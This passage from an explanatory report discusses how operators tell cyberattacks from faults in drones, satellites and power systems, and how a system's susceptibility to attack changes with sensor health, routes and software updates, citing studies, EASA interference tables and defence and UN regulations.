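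90 / (90 + 495) = 15 per cent.

A negative result is more informative than a positive one. The test is negative for 10 attacks and 9,405 faults, so only about 1 in 1,000 negatives is an attack.

Now suppose that nearby machines show the same anomaly, and that this is 20 times likelier under an attack than under a fault. The weight of the attacks rises by a factor of 20:

(90 × 20) / (90 × 20 + 495) = 78 per cent.

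This calculation assumes that the test and the comparison provide separate evidence. If the test already uses the other machines' readings, multiplying by 20 counts the same evidence twice.

The factor of 20 is an average over all faults, most of which affect one machine at a time, but a solar storm affects many at once. If records show that a storm was in progress and it would produce the same pattern as an attack, the comparison does not help tell the two apart, and the probability stays at about 15 per cent. An attacker could also wait for a storm as cover. The analyst then needs evidence that differs between the two causes, such as the size of the affected area, since a storm disturbs satellite signals over a wide region while a local transmitter affects receivers within its range.

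The result depends heavily on how common attacks are to begin with:

| Share of anomalies that are attacks | After a positive test | After a positive test and a matching anomaly nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 78% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 99% |

The last row might suit a drone flying near a war zone, but for most systems nobody knows which row applies. *Satellite Cybersecurity Across Orbital Altitudes* (2025) had to rely on studies of general anomalies and reliability because detailed data on cyberattacks against satellites are rarely public.

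Even a confirmed intrusion may not show whether an attack or a fault caused a failure. *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (2025) treats as confirmed a cyberattack on NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which it names as the control site for the X-ray satellite ROSAT. However, it considers it debatable whether a cyberattack caused the satellite's loss.

An operator can act without being sure of an attack. A 15 per cent chance of spoofing is enough to justify switching a drone to camera navigation, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but not grounding the fleet for a month or accusing a neighbouring country.

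### Detecting spoofing from a drone's movement

Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested whether AI models could detect spoofing without GPS data (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). The models used the speed, direction and duration of the drone's movements. This can work because a spoofed drone moves to correct a position error that doesn't exist.

The team used records of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks supplied a single false location, and others false coordinates that changed over time. The researchers kept 22 whole flights for testing, which was sensible because a model tested on other parts of its training flights might simply have recognised those flights.

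The team compared eight models. The best had already been trained on large collections of time-series data, and the team used the flight records to train a separate classifier to label short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. Given ten consecutive readings, Chronos scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

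That score comes from data in which more than half the flights were spoofed. A model that caught 97.5 per cent of spoofed stretches and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of normal ones would score about the same on such data. If only one stretch in 100 were spoofed, about three in four of that model's alerts would be false. Requiring several alerts in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, although a gust of wind could still cause several false alerts in a row.

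The study separated spoofed flights from normal ones, which is easier than separating spoofing from a fault. Harrison mentions no flights with a failing receiver or a worn motion sensor, either of which might also make a drone move abnormally. The team has so far analysed only recorded flights and plans to run the checks during flight next.

### Tracing where a reading changed

Telling an attack from a fault usually requires records from inside the computer as well as physical measurements. MAYDAY, a crash analysis method described in *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), matches a drone's flight path with its software logs. Analysts can use it to tell whether a crash came from pilot error, a disturbance such as wind, or a bug in the control software.

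Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, applied a similar idea to the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. They compare the same reading at three points: the measuring device in the field, the network message that carries it, and the log of the program that receives it. They then follow the value through the program's calculations. The table simplifies four of their five cases:

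| Actual cause | Reading in the field | Message and log | Program's calculations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Abnormal | Match the field | As expected | Fault |
| False data added in transit | Differs from the message | Match each other, not the field | As expected | Attack |
| Attack on the program's memory | Normal | Match the field | Unexpected change | Attack |
| Fault, plus a slightly altered message | Abnormal | Match each other, not the field | As expected | Attack, with the fault missed |

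In the first case, the device recorded a value of about 1.97 million, far outside its normal range, and the same number appeared in the message and the log. The value had not changed in transit, so the equipment was the likely cause. In the second case, the device recorded about 1.16 million but the message and log contained 1.43 million, so something had altered the value in transit.

The method gives a reason for its diagnosis, which an anomaly detector usually doesn't. It also depends less on how often attacks occur, because it locates where a value changed. But a mismatch between records doesn't prove intent, since a faulty network device can also corrupt a message. The method would also miss an attack that falsified the reading before the field device recorded it, as GPS spoofing does, because all three records would match.

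The cases demonstrate the method on event records that the researchers created, so they don't provide an error rate for real incidents. Ahsan and colleagues included the last case to show how the method can fail. The equipment was faulty, but an attacker also changed the reading in the message from 1.97 to 1.90 million. The analyst found the mismatch and concluded that false data had caused the failure. An operator who acted on that diagnosis would look for the attacker and leave the faulty equipment in service.

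## Susceptibility and how it changes over time

A system's susceptibility to a threat vector is how likely the threat vector is to degrade the system, and how badly, given the system's present condition and setting. Susceptibility can rise or fall without any change to the system's design. A drone with a dead backup sensor is more susceptible to jamming than a drone of the same design whose backup works, and both become more susceptible if they fly closer to a jammer.

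### Susceptibility and vulnerability in aircraft design

Military aircraft engineers use "susceptibility" more narrowly. Between 1964 and 1973 the United States lost about 5,000 aircraft in combat in Southeast Asia, roughly one for every 1,000 sorties, and engineers responded by developing the discipline of aircraft combat survivability. Robert Ball wrote a textbook on it, *The fundamentals of aircraft combat survivability analysis and design* (1985, second edition 2003). In a 2011 article for the magazine of the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office, Ball explains that an aircraft survives either by avoiding a hit or by withstanding one. Stealth helps an aircraft avoid hits, and fire protection in the fuel system helps it withstand them.

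Bryant (2021), in *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability*, expresses this as a product. Susceptibility is the chance that the aircraft is hit, and vulnerability is the chance that it is lost once hit:

chance of loss = susceptibility × vulnerability.

If 10 per cent of sorties end in a hit and 20 per cent of hits bring the aircraft down, 2 per cent of sorties end in a loss.

Computer security specialists use the same words differently, and Bryant expects neither group to give up its definitions. If a drone accepts a route file without checking who wrote it, a security specialist would call the missing check a vulnerability, while Ball would count it toward the drone's susceptibility because it makes a successful attack more likely. The broader meaning of susceptibility, which suits autonomous systems in general, covers both of Ball's factors.

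Ball also applies the discipline to threats that nobody intends, such as lightning, birds and a burst tank on board. On Apollo 13, one oxygen tank burst and damaged the spare beside it, and the crew lost their electrical power and air. Ball therefore wants designers to separate duplicate parts as well as provide them. US law has moved towards a similarly broad view. Bryant notes in a later briefing that the defence act for 2022 requires integrated survivability testing across all types of threat.

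### How a failed backup raises susceptibility

Suppose a fleet of drones loses satellite navigation on 5.7 per cent of trips, close to IATA's 2025 figure for airliners. Each drone has an inertial navigation system as a backup. After a loss, the trip fails 2 per cent of the time if the backup is healthy and 50 per cent of the time if it isn't. If h is the share of unhealthy backups, the share of trips that fail is

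0.057 × [(1 − h) × 0.02 + h × 0.5].

When the share of unhealthy backups rises from 1 to 10 per cent, failed trips rise from 1.4 to 3.9 per 1,000. In Ball's terms, susceptibility stays at 5.7 per cent, while vulnerability rises from about 2.5 to 6.8 per cent.

The table adds a more dangerous area, where drones lose satellite navigation on 20 per cent of trips:

| Unhealthy backups | Failures per 1,000 trips, 5.7% lose navigation | Failures per 1,000 trips, 20% lose navigation |
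|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| All | 28.5 | 100 |

The effects of poor fleet health and a dangerous area multiply. Moving the less healthy fleet to the dangerous area adds almost 10 failures per 1,000 trips, compared with fewer than 4 for the healthier fleet.

Ordinary trips look no different, because a drone with good satellite signals doesn't need its backup. Counting failed trips also reveals the change slowly. Over 1,000 trips, the fleet with 10 per cent unhealthy backups has about a one in four chance of two failures or fewer, which would look normal for the healthier fleet. Testing 100 backups directly would reveal about ten bad ones, compared with about one in the healthier fleet.

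The calculation assumes that the loss of navigation doesn't itself damage the backup. Spoofing can make this false on aircraft that use GPS to correct their inertial systems, and the true failure rate would then be higher.

### Counting the channels an attacker needs

One way to track susceptibility is to calculate how much of a system an attacker would have to control. Anand and colleagues' *resource metric* is the smallest number of channels an attacker must corrupt to alter a chosen channel without setting off the alarm. It complements their impact metric, which measures the most damage an undetected attack can do.

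An attacker who falsifies only one channel may be detected. An electric motor, for example, can produce only so much torque at a given speed. If the attacker falsifies only the speed reading, the reported speed and torque may form an impossible combination, which the operator can detect. To avoid this, the attacker has to falsify the torque reading as well.

Anand and colleagues give results for a standard test model of a power grid with 14 buses (connection points). An attacker who alters the commands to one of the five generators must also alter other generators or loads so that the effects cancel out at the operator's sensors. The model treats four loads as controllable, so with the other four generators, the attacker has eight devices to choose from.

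| Generator attacked | Further devices the attacker must corrupt | Likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 4 | Medium |
| G2 | 2 | High |
| G3 | 5 | Low |
| G4 | 4 | Medium |
| G5 | 6 | Low |

The ratings are based on the idea that an attack is more likely if it takes less effort. An operator with money to protect only one generator would choose G2. But the count treats all channels as equally hard to corrupt. If the commands to G5 and six other devices all pass through one poorly protected computer, a single break-in may be enough. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the grid's equations exactly and leaves no trace in the residual. An attacker who only has to stay below the alarm threshold might need fewer devices.

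The count can change abruptly when the system does. Anand and colleagues warn that a grid may be secure in one configuration but not after a small local grid disconnects from it. Researchers have developed a version of the metric that doesn't depend on the exact values in the equations. For large systems, the exact count is too slow to compute, so researchers calculate an upper limit instead. This can overstate the system's security, since an attacker may need only three when the upper limit is six.

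Broken sensors also affect these counts. An operator can work out a system's true state when p of its sensors are false only if the state could still be determined after removing any 2p sensors. A drone with three independent height sensors meets this condition for p = 1, because removing any two leaves one that gives the height. If one sensor dies, the drone can still fly normally, but a single false reading would leave it with two conflicting heights and no way to tell which is right. A health monitor's report of a dead sensor therefore also indicates a change in susceptibility to attack.

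### Mapping interference along a route

A system's operating environment can be tracked from outside the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes tables of the airspace regions most affected by satellite navigation interference. It builds them from the position-accuracy codes that airliners broadcast, which run from 0 to 11, and treats codes below 7 as poor (EASA, 2026).

For each region, EASA divides the number of aircraft with a poor code each day by the total number of aircraft, then averages the daily ratios over 7 and 30 days. It counts a poor code only if several aircraft in the same area have the problem and each broadcast a good code for long enough earlier in its flight. These conditions help to exclude aircraft with faulty receivers, but they could also exclude aircraft that take off inside a jammed area and never have a good signal. To look for spoofing, EASA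 checks whether an aircraft's successive positions imply a physically impossible speed.

In EASA's tables of 25 November 2026, Ankara ranked first over both 7 and 30 days. The Emirates region ranked second in the 7-day table but was absent from the 30-day table, which lists 49 regions. An operator who planned a route using only the 30-day table would have missed one of that week's worst-affected areas. The omission is odd because the last seven days make up almost a quarter of the 30-day period and should have raised the region's average. EASA publishes the ranks without the ratios, so a reader can't check whether the region fell below a cut-off. Bucharest had a mark for spoofing in the 30-day table but not in the 7-day one.

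Like IATA's loss rate, the tables describe conditions for airliners, not for low-flying drones. The method also needs enough traffic to give a meaningful ratio, so it works poorly in areas that airlines avoid, possibly because of the interference.

EASA advises that airlines may choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the broadcast data already give a more complete picture. It says they should still report all spoofing, and cases in which GPS doesn't recover or a backup such as inertial navigation is unavailable. Reports of unavailable backups are especially useful because, unlike a map of interference, they provide some evidence about h, the share of unhealthy backups.

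### Updating probabilities with new evidence

Analysts can use a *Bayesian network* to combine a system's health, setting and known weaknesses in one estimate. The network is a diagram of the system's components, with arrows from each component to those it affects. Each component has a table of the probabilities of its possible states, given the states of the components that affect it. When an analyst enters a new fact, such as a failed sensor, software recalculates the other probabilities.

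A single check on the drone's backup shows how the updating works. Suppose 10 per cent of backups are unhealthy, and a preflight test catches 80 per cent of those without ever rejecting a healthy one. Out of 1,000 drones, 900 have healthy backups and pass, and 20 have unhealthy backups and also pass. The probability that a drone that passed has an unhealthy backup is

20 / (900 + 20) = 2.2 per cent.

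If the operator grounds the drones that fail the test, expected failures fall from 3.9 to 1.7 per 1,000 trips, so even an imperfect test can be worthwhile.

In *Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol (2020) built much larger networks, including one for a traffic signal controller that communicates with vehicles. They based the components on a US reference design and the probabilities on published threat ratings and the CVSS scoring system. The controller could be in one of five states, from unaffected to critically affected. Its chance of being unaffected by an attack was 93 per cent with a working redundant sensor and 73 per cent without one.

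They then put these probabilities into a traffic simulation with 25 junctions. The attacks increased average delays by 4 per cent when the controllers had redundant sensors and by 17 per cent when they didn't. At an isolated junction, the increases were 15 and 125 per cent. Losing a sensor can therefore make little difference on a normal day but a large difference during an attack.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the numbers, because Comert and colleagues had to assume the input probabilities. For example, they assumed that a "medium" threat corresponds to a probability of at most 50 per cent. When they varied the inputs at random, the average vulnerability score without a sensor was 1.2 out of 10, with a plausible range of 0 to 4.8.

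### Attacks with no track record

The main objection to tracking susceptibility is that past rates are a poor guide to an adversary who hasn't acted yet. EASA can measure interference because it happens every day. But if nobody has ever tampered with a delivery company's route files, its records will contain no attacks even if the first is a day away. Bryant similarly points out that engineers can estimate the effects of guns and missiles on aircraft from more than a century of air combat, but nobody has yet used cyberweapons against aircraft on a large scale.

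In place of records, Bryant asks experts to estimate the probability of each step in an attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded. One example has these average estimates:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An attacker has a working cyberweapon and is looking for the aircraft | 79.1% |
| The attacker finds the aircraft's systems | 64.4% |
| The attacker finds a path and launches the attack | 64.9% |
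| The malicious code gets into the aircraft | 66.3% |
| Something triggers the code | 81.9% |
| The aircraft or its mission is lost | 90.0% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to a susceptibility of 18 per cent, as Ball defines it. Multiplying that by a vulnerability of 90 per cent gives a 16 per cent chance of loss. Bryant's model gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 20 per cent, which seems far too narrow for a kind of attack with almost no history. The interval reflects only how uncertain the experts said they were. Bryant recommends chains of probabilities like this one mainly for finding where a design change would help most. They suit that purpose better because halving the probability of any step halves the result, whatever the other probabilities are.

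*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) estimates likelihood from the attacker's point of view instead. It reviews 56 papers on physical attacks against the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and scores eight types of attack on factors such as cost, stealth and ease of use. Some laser attacks work well in tests, but the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to passers-by. Printed images, patches and camouflage coatings received the highest risk scores. This ranking is sensible for vandals and petty criminals but less reliable for governments, which may not be deterred by a $10,000 price.

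Structural measures avoid the objection because they don't use past rates. An attacker who wants to alter generator G2 undetected needs two further devices because of how the grid is connected, and that number would be the same if nobody had ever attacked a power grid. But the number measures only how hard an attack is, and a system that is easy to attack may not interest anyone.

But an operator can make many decisions without knowing the attack rate. In the backup example, if the share of unhealthy backups rises from 1 to 10 per cent, failures increase by a factor of 2.7, whether drones lose satellite navigation on 5.7 per cent of trips or on every trip. The operator can measure the condition of the backups and test how well drones manage without satellite navigation, all without an attacker. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a forecast of how many attacks will succeed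 next year than to a decision about which part to repair.

An attacker with inside information can make even the comparison unreliable. Someone who knew which drones had bad backups could jam only those, and half of the affected trips would fail. Operators therefore have reason to keep health records confidential and to repair a failed backup soon after recording the failure.

### When to reassess

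Because susceptibility can change overnight, a fixed annual review isn't enough. If a backup fails in January, the drone could fly without protection until December. Operators also need to reassess after events that change one of the inputs:

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | How the system responds to inputs, and what normal readings look like | Repeat safety and attack tests, and recalculate the resource metric |
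| New route | Interference, obstacles and the people below | Recent interference data and a fresh survey |
| Newly published flaw | The effort an attacker needs | Whether the system has the flaw, and who could reach it |
| Failed backup | The consequences of losing the main system | Whether to repair, restrict or ground the vehicle |

A new obstacle can make a familiar route effectively new to an autonomous system. In Tolleson, a crane went up about two hours before the first drone hit it, and the drones themselves had not changed.

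The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testing continue after the military has accepted a system, because autonomous systems are often too complex to test completely beforehand and many of the most serious failures are very rare. If a failure happens once in 10,000 trips, for instance, a trial of 1,000 trips has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. The department advises monitoring systems in service through their logs and telemetry, testing them regularly in realistic scenarios, and having specialist teams try to break them. It acknowledges that this takes staff and money and can disrupt operations.

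The guidebook is advice, but it reproduces binding rules for autonomous weapons from the department's Directive 3000.09. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, that state needs its own tests, and a larger change may require testing the whole system again. The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor its design and operating environment for changes that call for more testing. These rules clearly cover a software update or a new area of operation. A failed backup changes neither the design nor the environment, so it might not trigger a retest, although the monitoring the guidebook recommends should reveal it.

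For road vehicles, UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a continuing duty of the manufacturer. Besides assessing the risks before approval, the manufacturer must keep the assessment current, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and respond within a reasonable time. It must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year, and the certificate for its cybersecurity management system lasts no more than three years. Regulation 155 therefore covers a newly published flaw more directly than the US directive does. But it deals only with cyber threats, so it doesn't cover a car's worn-out backup sensor unless an attacker could exploit the fault. A companion rule, Regulation 156, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects a vehicle's approval.
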